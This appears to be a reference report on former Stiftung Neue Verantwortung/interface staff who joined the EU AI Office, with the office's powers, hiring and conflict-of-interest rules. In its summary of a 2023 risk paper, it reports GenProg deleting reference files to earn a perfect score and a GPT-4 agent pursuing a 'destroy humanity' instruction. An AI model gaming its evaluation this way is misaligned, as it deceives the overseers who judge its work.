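# Former staff of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in the EU AI Office and European AI policy

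## The Berlin think tank and the EU AI Office

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) is the former name of interface, a non-profit technology policy think tank in Berlin. Some of its former fellows and staff now work on artificial intelligence policy elsewhere. The best documented case is Sabrina Küspert, who became a policy officer in the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and helps carry out the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The think tank may be a "talent pipeline", where people trained at one organisation regularly take posts at another, or a few people may simply have changed jobs.

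### From one-year platform to technology think tank

SNV began in 2008 as a platform where young professionals from companies, research institutions and civil-society organisations spent a year working on social issues, publishing their ideas and making contacts in Berlin. interface's *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe*, the organisation's account of itself, links the founding to the financial crisis and to a belief that government, business, academia and civil society had to tackle the problems of the time together. SNV's German name means roughly "New Responsibility Foundation", but it is legally a registered association.

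After a change on the board at the end of 2014, SNV hired a permanent staff from several disciplines and turned to technology and its effects on society. It aimed to fill a gap among German think tanks and become the place where policy-makers in Germany would go with questions about information technology. Everyone in its earlier one-year platform had left by design, but permanent employees would become alumni only when they found other work.

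On 31 January 2024, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) announced that it would change its name to interface within a few months as part of a turn to Europe. It argued that no country could handle the challenges of technology alone, and said its experts were already working across Europe on AI, platform regulation, cybersecurity, government surveillance and semiconductors. It also wanted a name that people outside Germany could pronounce. The headquarters remain in Berlin, and interface plans to build a team across the continent.

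interface now runs programmes on cybersecurity policy, platform regulation, AI governance, the global chip industry, and digital rights and surveillance. Anna Wohlfarth, the executive director, is the only member of the management board. Stefan Heumann, who used to share the board with Wohlfarth, sits on the advisory board, alongside academics, people from foundations and two people from the technology industry: Christian Bär of the software company DATEV and Klaus Landefeld of eco, an association of internet companies. interface refuses money from companies directly affected by the policies it addresses, but that rule is about funding and does not keep industry off the advisory board.

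### Why interface exists and how it works

interface justifies its existence with an argument about pay. Technology changes fast and business models are opaque, so officials need specialised knowledge to keep up. People with that knowledge can earn ten times as much in the private sector, according to interface, which offers no source for the figure. The state therefore lacks expertise, and companies and industry groups often supply it instead. interface regards this as a serious problem for democracy, since the firms that advise the state have an interest in what it decides.

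Its remedy is to give advice from outside government. Staff write introductory explainers, proposals for regulation and long-term strategies. They also brief politicians, appear at parliamentary hearings and criticise policies they consider ineffective or harmful. All publications are free to read. Although interface says it wants to recruit new talent for its own programmes and networks, it does not list placing staff in public office among its aims.

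The think tank interface assumes that no single organisation has all the knowledge a problem requires, so for each problem it gathers people from companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and the state. It values skill and independent thinking over seniority and academic rank. These outside experts test and refine proposals in workshops. Where basic research is missing, in-house technologists collect data or examine algorithms, sometimes with hired engineers.

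A method like this suits younger researchers, who can contribute without a professorship or a long career in a ministry. It also involves many people the organisation has never employed. Someone who attended a workshop or commented on a draft has a link to SNV or interface, but is not a former employee.

### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office one week before SNV announced its new name, though neither announcement refers to the other. The office's legal basis, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), took effect on 21 February 2024. The Commission did not want to wait for the AI Act to enter into force on 1 August of that year, because it needed people to prepare the new rules.

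The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, rather than a separate agency. It follows the Commission's internal procedures, so its staff join on the Commission's terms. The decision did not promise new permanent posts. DG CONNECT had to find officials among its existing staff, while money from the EU's Digital Europe Programme covered "external statutory staff", chiefly people on fixed-term contracts. In 2024, such a contract was probably the easier way for an outsider to join.

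The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025) had listed five units in the EU AI Office. The office has more than 125 staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, came from the computer science department at Oxford.

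Much of the AI Office's work concerns general-purpose models. It develops tests of what these models can do, watches for unforeseen risks, investigates possible breaches of the rules and helps prepare the Commission's decisions. It also promotes the use of AI in Europe, supports start-ups, takes part in international talks and provides the secretariat for the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A post in the AI Office may therefore have little to do with supervising AI companies.

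Experts can also contribute to the office's work without joining its staff. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises on enforcement and can alert the office to systemic risks. An Advisory Forum includes companies, academics, civil society and think tanks.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI as examples of such harm. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the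 risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). During the first year, the AI Office could ask providers to cooperate, but it could not compel them until 2 August 2026.

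Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the new powers as a sequence of increasing severity:

1. The office can demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91).
2. If the information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
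3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case it can require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it (Article 93).

Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself. By contrast, 27 national authorities enforce EU data protection law, and Christoph argues that this has slowed enforcement.

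The office started with the mildest of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission took a harder tone in September, when a journalist asked it about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it could even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The AI Office still says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a provider about how it meets the rules, and to use formal powers where those fail.

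### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. It also widened the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models.

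The AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. It normally supervises a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model, while a national authority is usually responsible if an unrelated company built the chatbot. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

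The rule on models and systems from the same group has exceptions. For example, national authorities remain responsible for systems related to products that already have their own EU safety rules, and for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

For the systems it supervises, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. A company that ignores the office's orders risks periodic payments of up to 5 percent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Using these market inspection powers requires investigators and lawyers as well as people who understand AI models.

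The legislators called in the preamble for enough "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise", but the binding article provides only for "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how providers can fulfil them. The AI Office led the drafting, with AI developers, scientists and other experts taking part. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

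Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act and, according to the Commission's guidelines, should expect more requests for information. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed as of May 2026, when Christoph described it as the most prominent company outside the code.

### Ways into the Commission

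Titles such as "policy officer" indicate little about a person's contract. The Commission employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents, and hosts seconded national experts. Applicants for staff posts must in most cases be EU citizens and know two official EU languages, according to *Eligibility requirements* by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which organises recruitment for the EU institutions. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the citizenship rule has made it harder for the AI Office to find specialists.

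**Permanent officials** are EU civil servants whom the institutions appoint for an indefinite period through open competitions. University graduates can compete for entry-level administrator posts without work experience, while specialist competitions require experience in the field. Successful candidates join a reserve list, from which the institutions may or may not hire. Euronews (2026) reported that 50,000 to 60,000 people were expected to apply for 1,490 places on the list in the 2026 graduate competition, the first in seven years.

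Temporary agents apply for advertised posts and do highly specialised work for a limited time. In 2025 the AI Office used a single notice to recruit temporary administrators at grades from AD5, the entry level for graduates, to AD12, so both junior and experienced candidates could apply.

**Contract agents** do manual or administrative work, or add capacity in specialised fields where officials are not available. Their contracts are generally fixed-term. Candidates can register in a database that recruiters search, or answer a specific call. Posts in the highest contract group typically require a university degree. The European Commission (2026) seeks about 40 contract agents for the AI Office during 2027, as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus had called for permanent personnel.

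**Seconded national experts** remain employees of another organisation, which normally continues to pay their salary. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment*, which a recruitment notice of February 2026 still applied. An expert needs at least three years of relevant experience and twelve months with the current employer. A secondment initially lasts between six months and two years and can be extended to four years, or exceptionally six. Experts assist Commission staff, may not perform middle or senior management duties, and may not take instructions from their home employer or anyone else outside the Commission.

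The employer is normally a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission can also accept, case by case, an expert from an independent university or research organisation that does not distribute profits. A non-profit think tank might qualify with specific approval, but the employee would have to stay on its payroll throughout. Someone who leaves a think tank and then joins the Commission as a contract or temporary agent has changed employers.

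## Sabrina Küspert: from think tank fellow to the AI Office

Sabrina Küspert is a policy officer in the AI Office, where she works on the governance of general-purpose AI and helps carry out the AI Act, according to Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert*, a short biography on a University of Cambridge website. The biography is undated but must be from February 2024 or later, because the AI Office began work that month. It does not show when Küspert joined, her unit, her type of contract, or whether she still holds the post in December 2026.

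### Career before the AI Office

The earliest job listed in Küspert's published biographies was at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, where she helped set up its Responsible AI practice and advised companies and public bodies on emerging technologies. She then researched trustworthy AI at the University of Oxford.

Küspert was a fellow at SNV during her time at Oxford. She held both positions in July 2023, according to the author notes in *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), which she wrote with Pegah Maham, but neither position has a published start date. Maham ran SNV's programme on AI and data science as project director. The paper's page on interface's website lists both women as former team members, so the label covers both fellows and programme heads.

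From September 2023 to August 2024, Küspert was a fellow of the Mercator Kolleg, a German programme for people who want to work in international affairs. Stiftung Mercator's *Sabrina Küspert* lists her project as "Global Governance for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". Her main subject was still general-purpose AI, including the role Germany and Europe could play through the AI Act.

She also worked for the Commission as a "Seconded Policy Expert" and negotiated the AI Act on its behalf. The Cambridge biography gives no dates for this secondment. Her SNV and Mercator Kolleg biographies do not mention it, which suggests it began after July 2023. The EU institutions reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), and the Act entered into force the following August. The secondment therefore probably overlapped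 with the Mercator fellowship.

### The Mercator Kolleg and the secondment

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation, and the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, which supports gifted students, run the Mercator Kolleg in cooperation with the German Foreign Office. The call for applications for Küspert's year offered 20 places (Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, 2022). Applicants needed a very good degree, at least a year of full-time work, six months' experience abroad and a project of their own design.

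Fellows spend twelve months working at two or three organisations with international activities, such as think tanks, non-governmental organisations or companies, and attend seminars on foreign policy. In *Studienstiftung und Stiftung Mercator bieten Plätze in ihrem Fellowship-Programm* (2022), the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes promised fellows €1,800 a month during stays abroad, plus money for travel, conferences, coaching and language courses.

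The Kolleg probably did not arrange Küspert's secondment, because fellows normally find their own hosts, and Germany's Foreign Office describes the placements as self-organised. Whether the Kolleg paid for the secondment is unknown. If the Commission was one of her host organisations, its monthly stipend may have covered some of her living costs. However, the Kolleg's biography of her does not list the Commission, and her Cambridge biography does not mention the Kolleg.

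Under the Commission's usual rules for seconded national experts, the Kolleg is unlikely to have been Küspert's formal sponsor, because its fellows receive a stipend and move between hosts rather than staying with one employer. She may have had a different arrangement, since "Seconded Policy Expert" is not the title used in those rules.

Stiftung Mercator also supported the SNV programme in which Küspert co-wrote her 2023 paper. There is no evidence that SNV played any part in her selection for the fellowship, though the shared funder might have helped her hear about it. The call was public and open to graduates in every subject.

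### The 2023 risk map

Maham and Küspert published *Governing General Purpose AI* on 20 July 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. The paper sorts nine risks into three classes: unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. It illustrates them with incidents and scenarios but does not rank them or estimate how likely they are.

**Risks from unreliability** arise because developers cannot fully predict, explain or control what their models do. They include discrimination, false information, privacy violations and accidents. In one experiment, women appeared in only 7 percent of the pictures of doctors generated by the image model Stable Diffusion, although 39 percent of US doctors are women. A lawyer in New York relied on false legal research from ChatGPT because it had seemed competent.

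Accidents can also happen when a system meets its target in a way its designers did not intend. Maham and Küspert give the example of GenProg, a program for repairing faulty code. Its score depended on how closely its output matched reference solutions. GenProg deleted the files containing the solutions and produced no output, which earned it a perfect score. GenProg was not a general-purpose model, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in a system that controls medicine doses or a power grid.

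**Misuse risks** remain even if a model is completely reliable, because people can use it to do harm. The paper covers cybercrime, biological weapons and political misuse, such as disinformation and surveillance. In one of its examples, researchers used an AI model to design toxic molecules. Within hours, the model produced known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. In another, users told an AI agent built on GPT-4 to "destroy humanity". It researched nuclear weapons, posted on Twitter and tried to recruit another agent, but could not carry out the plan.

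**Systemic risks**, as the paper defines them, arise because a few companies dominate AI development and society adopts their models quickly. Economic power could concentrate further, a small number of models could spread the same values to millions of people, and schools and labour markets could struggle to adapt. When Maham asked ChatGPT why rent caps were bad, it listed only arguments against them, but when she asked why they were good, it gave arguments on both sides. One pair of questions is weak evidence of political bias, though the paper also cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers to a voting questionnaire were closest to those of the German Green party.

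The paper acknowledges that its classes overlap. For example, an unreliable model can make it easier to spread disinformation, and biased training data can worsen economic inequality.

### Which company should carry which duty

Five months before the risk map, on 10 February, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) published *The value chain of general-purpose AI* with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They wrote about the companies that develop, adapt and use general-purpose models, and argued that lawmakers should give each responsibility to the company best equipped to carry it. Which company that is depends partly on how the developer releases its model.

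Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it through an application programming interface (API), a connection between two pieces of software. These developers can set conditions for access, monitor use and respond to misuse. Customers can build products without understanding the model's technical details or owning powerful computers, but they may be unable to test or retrain it fully.

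With an open-source release, anyone can download the model or parts of it, inspect it and change it. The original developer loses control over how people use it. Customers gain more freedom but need their own computing power.

Küspert and colleagues see a difficult trade-off between offering a model through an API and releasing it openly. API access allows more safeguards but leaves control with the most powerful companies. Open release lets more people study and improve a model, but it had already led to racist and sexist output and to lawsuits over copyrighted images.

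The article describes roughly how companies divide the work in practice. The original developer designs and trains the model, and sometimes tests its general accuracy, robustness and security. The company that builds a product on it chooses the purpose, influences or supplies the data for further training, and can test the product in the setting where people will use it. The article does not give a complete list of each company's legal duties.

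Their one firm recommendation about the law was that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same however a developer releases its model, because different requirements could distort the market. They said regulators could still check compliance in different ways, and should distinguish volunteers who share their work from companies that release open-source models as part of a business strategy. The article also called for strong technical expertise in government and for independent researchers to be able to assess models.

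In the July paper, Maham and Küspert took a clearer position on the developer's role. They argued that the developers of general-purpose models might be the only ones able to reduce the risks effectively, because they have the necessary information, access and expertise. A company that builds a product on the model inherits flaws that it may be unable to find or correct. Maham and Küspert did not trust developers to regulate themselves, since much of the harm could fall on users, other companies or society.

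### Comparison with the AI Act

The AI Act places duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models, as Maham and Küspert wanted. Article 53 also requires these providers to give technical information to companies that build AI systems on their models. This partly addresses the problem of inherited flaws, but a company with good documentation may still be unable to correct a model it does not control.

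Other companies in the chain have duties too. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, companies that fine-tune models, companies that integrate them into products, and those that deploy the products. This division is more detailed than the 2023 article's, which separates original developers from their customers.

The Act departs from that article in its treatment of open-source models. Article 53 exempts providers from the documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and certain other information. The duties on copyright and training content still apply. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the equal treatment that Küspert and colleagues recommended exists only for the most capable models.

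The Act also uses the term "systemic risk" differently from Maham and Küspert, who use it for the effects of concentrated power and rapid adoption. Most of the harms that the Commission lists under the Act, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, would be misuse or accidents on the SNV map.

The two meanings can still overlap. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the Act's definition and interprets it as covering threats to entire societies or economies. It reviews 86 papers and identifies 13 categories of risk, from environmental harm and structural discrimination to loss of control. On this broad reading, some of the economic and social effects in the SNV paper could count as systemic risks under the Act.

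Maham and Küspert did not expect the Act to deal with every risk on their map. A law that regulates AI providers can do little about the distribution of income, for example. They also suggested public education, redistributive policies, funding for safety research and international agreements.

### Did the papers influence the law?

Both papers appeared before the political agreement of December 2023, and Küspert worked for the Commission on the negotiations, so she could have brought ideas from her research into that work.

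But the main ideas were already circulating. Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, had criticised the draft Act for assuming that a single company places an AI system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven forms the value chain could take and considered how the Act might cover general-purpose models. *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (Muller, 2023), a statement to a committee of the German parliament, reported proposals that ranged from leaving such models out of the Act to giving them a separate status.

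The EU's legislators had also taken positions before the SNV paper appeared. Maham and Küspert report that the Council, which represents the member states, proposed direct rules for general-purpose AI at the end of 2022, and the European Parliament did so in June 2023. They quote the Parliament's proposals for risk reduction, independent evaluation and oversight by an AI Office. Where the final Act resembles their paper on these points, the Parliament's text is the more obvious source. The Parliament later secured binding rules for these models despite opposition from several member states, including Germany.

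The Bennett School's *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a note for a Cambridge conference, cites the value-chain article for the distinction between open-source models and access through an API. The citation is evidence of academic interest in the article, but not of who wrote the law.

No source credits Küspert with any specific provision of the Act or the Code of Practice, and her biography does not mention the Code. The final version of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025). Innovation News Network's *EU finalises General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ahead of AI Act rollout* reports that thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties.

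## Where other former staff went, and how the AI Office finds its people

Pegah Maham, Küspert's co-author on the 2023 risk map, now works for a company that the AI Office supervises. At SNV she directed the project on AI and data science. *Pegah Maham*, her speaker profile for the 2023 DLD technology conference, lists her interests as measuring and forecasting progress in AI, its risks, and how to govern it effectively. She has since become a policy development and strategy manager at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to *Pegah Maham*, her profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Neither profile shows when she changed jobs or whether she held another post in between.

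Maham works on Google DeepMind's Frontier Policy Development team, which deals with the most capable AI models. She covers biosecurity and the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Her subjects include risk assessment, external testing, transparency and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These subjects closely match the AI Act's duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

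Maham's co-author on the risk map therefore joined the regulator, and Maham joined a company it regulates. No public evidence shows that the two deal with each other at work. They argued in the paper that developers should not be left to regulate themselves, but someone who holds that view can still work for a developer and help it comply with the law. Maham's move fits interface's argument that companies compete with the state for specialists, although her reasons are not public.

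### Other documented moves

Lisa Soder's career most resembles Küspert's. She was acting head of technical AI governance at interface before she became a policy officer in the AI Office, where she works on best practices for developers of the most advanced models, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. This biography is the only evidence for the move and has no starting date. Soder probably joined after 20 March 2025, when interface published a paper she wrote with Amin Oueslati, listed in interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*. They argued that the Code of Practice must require third-party assessments, so she was already working on the rules for general-purpose models.

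Before joining the AI Office, Soder also held fellowships at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British institute, and was a visiting researcher at Stanford. It is hard to tell which of these positions helped her most. Both she and Küspert had also worked at Boston Consulting Group, so their careers are as good evidence of a pipeline from the consultancy as from the think tank.

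Stefan Heumann went to another think tank. He was on SNV's management board and helped build its work on technology and public policy, according to Lawfare's *Stefan Heumann*. Stiftung Mercator's *Stefan Heumann leitet künftig die neue Agora Digitale Transformation* (2022) announced that he would run the foundation's new non-profit think tank on digital policy and democracy from 1 January 2023. He is also a member of interface's advisory board.

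Julian Jaursch researched platform regulation as a project director at interface, and by 2025 he was working on German and EU enforcement of the Digital Services Act, according to *Julian Jaursch*, his speaker profile for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The profile doesn't name his employer, which may be a public authority or another organisation that works on enforcement.

| Person | Role at SNV or interface | Later post | Kind of employer |
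|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrina Küspert | Fellow, SNV | Policy officer, AI Office | EU institution |
| Lisa Soder | Acting head of technical AI governance, interface | Policy officer, AI Office | EU institution |
| Pegah Maham | Project director for AI and data science, SNV | Policy development and strategy manager, Google DeepMind | AI company |
| Stefan Heumann | Member of the management board, SNV | Managing director, Agora Digitale Transformation | Non-profit think tank |
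| Julian Jaursch | Project director for the digital public sphere, interface | Work on enforcement of the Digital Services Act | Not named |

None of these five people is known to have gone to the European Parliament or a national ministry. There is no clear public record of where three other former SNV staff, Philippe Lorenz, Kate Saslow and Leonie Beining, went next. Lorenz led SNV's project on AI and foreign policy, according to *Philippe Lorenz*, a profile from ITIF, a Washington think tank that hosted him at an event in January 2019. All three are missing from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Experts*, a staff list from the organisation's last period under that name.

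Jan-Peter Kleinhans does appear on that list, as director of the work on technology and geopolitics, which included computer chips. interface now names Julia Hess as head of its chip programme. Kleinhans may have left or only changed roles.

At least one person moved the other way, from government to the think tank. Siddhi Pal advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on digital skills before joining interface to study AI and labour markets, according to interface's *Siddhi Pal*.

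### The AI Office's staff

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (2026) that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Müller had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

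Stan's report on the start of enforcement that August gave a lower figure of 36 for the team that evaluates models. The two sources may have counted different groups, or some people may have left.

When the Commission set out the office's structure in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats' summary, *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership in trustworthy artificial intelligence*. The office reached that number about two years later. Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but based on the June figure, the office seems to have fallen short. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the units for compliance and safety alone needed at least 200 people.

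### Why hiring is difficult

Pay is one obstacle to recruitment. AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector.

The problem is probably smaller for think tank researchers, who may find an AI Office salary attractive even if an engineer at an AI company would not. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the same salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

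Recruitment also takes months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

Nationality narrows the choice further, through the citizenship rule and through pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth thought this balance was more likely an implicit political wish than a fixed rule. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a communications team leader in the AI Office, lists Germany among 15 countries with too few nationals on the Commission's staff. It encourages their citizens to apply but reserves no posts for them. German researchers at a Berlin think tank might therefore have a slight advantage.

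Pal, then a senior policy researcher at interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists would be very small even if the office could hire more people. Many move to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer European AI centres such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

According to her colleagues' figures in interface's *Artificial Intelligence*, on average 30 percent of the EU's AI professionals are foreign nationals, which the publication describes as a dependence on talent from outside the EU. If most of them have no EU passport, the citizenship rule also prevents the AI Office from hiring a large part of the workforce that already lives in Europe.

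The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, grew faster than the AI Office. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts and pay more than normal civil service rates. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025, so the office had to replace specialists as well as recruit new ones.

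### Other routes into the office

Friederike Grosse-Holz went the other way, from the UK institute to the AI Office. CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, a speaker profile from a data protection conference, describes a background in biology and AI safety and work at the institute on the combination of AI and the life sciences. This experience is directly useful to the AI Office, which must judge whether a model could help someone cause a biological incident. The profile lists Grosse-Holz's current role as "Lead of AI Safety".

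The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, had been a researcher at Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller, another early member, came from Google. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in two rounds in 2024. These appointments were part of a broad search for technical skills, and experience in policy research at SNV would have been only one of many relevant backgrounds.

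Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Governance seconded Alex Moltzau to the AI Office, and he joined on the day it opened, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. He led work on regulatory sandboxes in the regulation and compliance unit. These sandboxes let companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. He also gathered signatories for the AI Pact, in which companies promise to apply parts of the AI Act early.

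Moltzau had earlier worked for a Norwegian consortium of AI researchers, but a ministry seconded him to Brussels. There is no comparable record of SNV or interface sending Küspert or Soder. Secondment also lets the office use expertise from Norway, whose citizens cannot normally take the Commission's staff posts because the country is outside the EU.

Some staff join the AI Office from within the Commission. Eoghan O'Neill, a senior policy officer in the AI Office, previously helped enforce the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to South Summit's *Eoghan O'Neill*.

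The recruitment rules can favour such insiders. For the communications post, EU officials and people who had passed an EU competition had priority, and the Commission could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit. Applicants also needed at least five years' experience of speaking for a public institution, which few think tank researchers have. Not every post has these conditions, and for one category of temporary agent, the Commission can advertise publicly without first offering the post to its own staff.

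### The share of former SNV and interface staff

Küspert and Soder are the only former SNV or interface staff known to have joined the AI Office. They make up at most about 1.4 percent of its staff of more than 140. If both worked in the AI safety unit, they would make up almost 5 percent of it, but their biographies do not name their units.

Even the count of two is uncertain. It may miss people, because many officials have no public biography and others may leave a short fellowship out of theirs. It may also wrongly include Küspert, because her Bennett School profile is undated and she may have left before the June 2026 count.

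The percentage also depends heavily on the size of the AI Office. SNV's late staff list had only 12 names, so a think tank of that size could not have supplied a large part of the office. Two recruits are a much larger share of the think tank's staff than of the office's. A better test of a pipeline would compare the proportion of SNV and interface leavers who went to the AI Office with the proportion at similar think tanks. This would require a full list of former staff and their next jobs, including those who left public life.

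A headcount also cannot measure influence. A policy officer who works on rules for advanced models may affect the enforcement of the AI Act more than a colleague who promotes robotics research. But both work in a hierarchy, and the Commission makes the formal decisions.

### Conflicts of interest

The EU Staff Regulations, which govern employment in the EU institutions, set rules for people who join and leave. Under Article 11, candidates must declare any actual or potential conflict of interest before they are hired, and the institution must examine it. Article 11a bars officials from handling matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, such as a financial or family interest.

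Article 16 requires former officials to tell their institution about any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work during their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials also may not, in principle, lobby their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for. These rules largely apply to temporary and contract agents too.

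The rules on leaving matter to the AI Office because many of its contracts are fixed-term. The temporary contract for the communications post runs for up to four years and can be extended once by up to two more. A specialist who then joined a model provider would raise a more serious concern than one who moved to the UK institute, another public body. The Staff Regulations did not apply to Maham's move to Google DeepMind because she left a private think tank.

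The rules for new staff deal more easily with shares or family ties than with opinions. Soder publicly argued for compulsory third-party assessments before she joined the office that oversees the Code of Practice, and she may now have to advise on the same question. Her position does not give her a financial interest, and a regulator that excluded everyone with published views would lose many of the people who know the subject. Managers can still ask for a second opinion when an official assesses a proposal she once campaigned for.

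Think tanks are also a useful source of recruits because their staff already know the law and the policy debate, and may accept public-sector pay. Because interface limits corporate funding, its former staff are less likely to have ties to the companies they supervise than recruits from AI companies, who may still own shares in their former employers or hope to return to them.

Critics worry about who funds think tanks. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz objected in 2024 to a programme that let outside organisations place AI fellows in federal agencies. He feared the fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

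The same article cautions that an official's ties to a think tank do not prove that it or its donors dictated the official's opinions. Its examples are two officials with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Cruz's concern applies most strongly when an outside organisation keeps paying someone who works in government. An official who has resigned from a think tank no longer depends on its donors for a salary, though she may share their priorities or hope to return.

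A dispute over an appointment from business involves more direct interests. Four campaign groups made a complaint against Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens and sits on the boards of the energy company Bloom Energy and the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*, 2026). A few days earlier, the Commission had said he would suspend several board roles, including those at Google Cloud and C3.ai, until the end of the term in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026).

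## Ties with CSET, GovAI and other European think tanks

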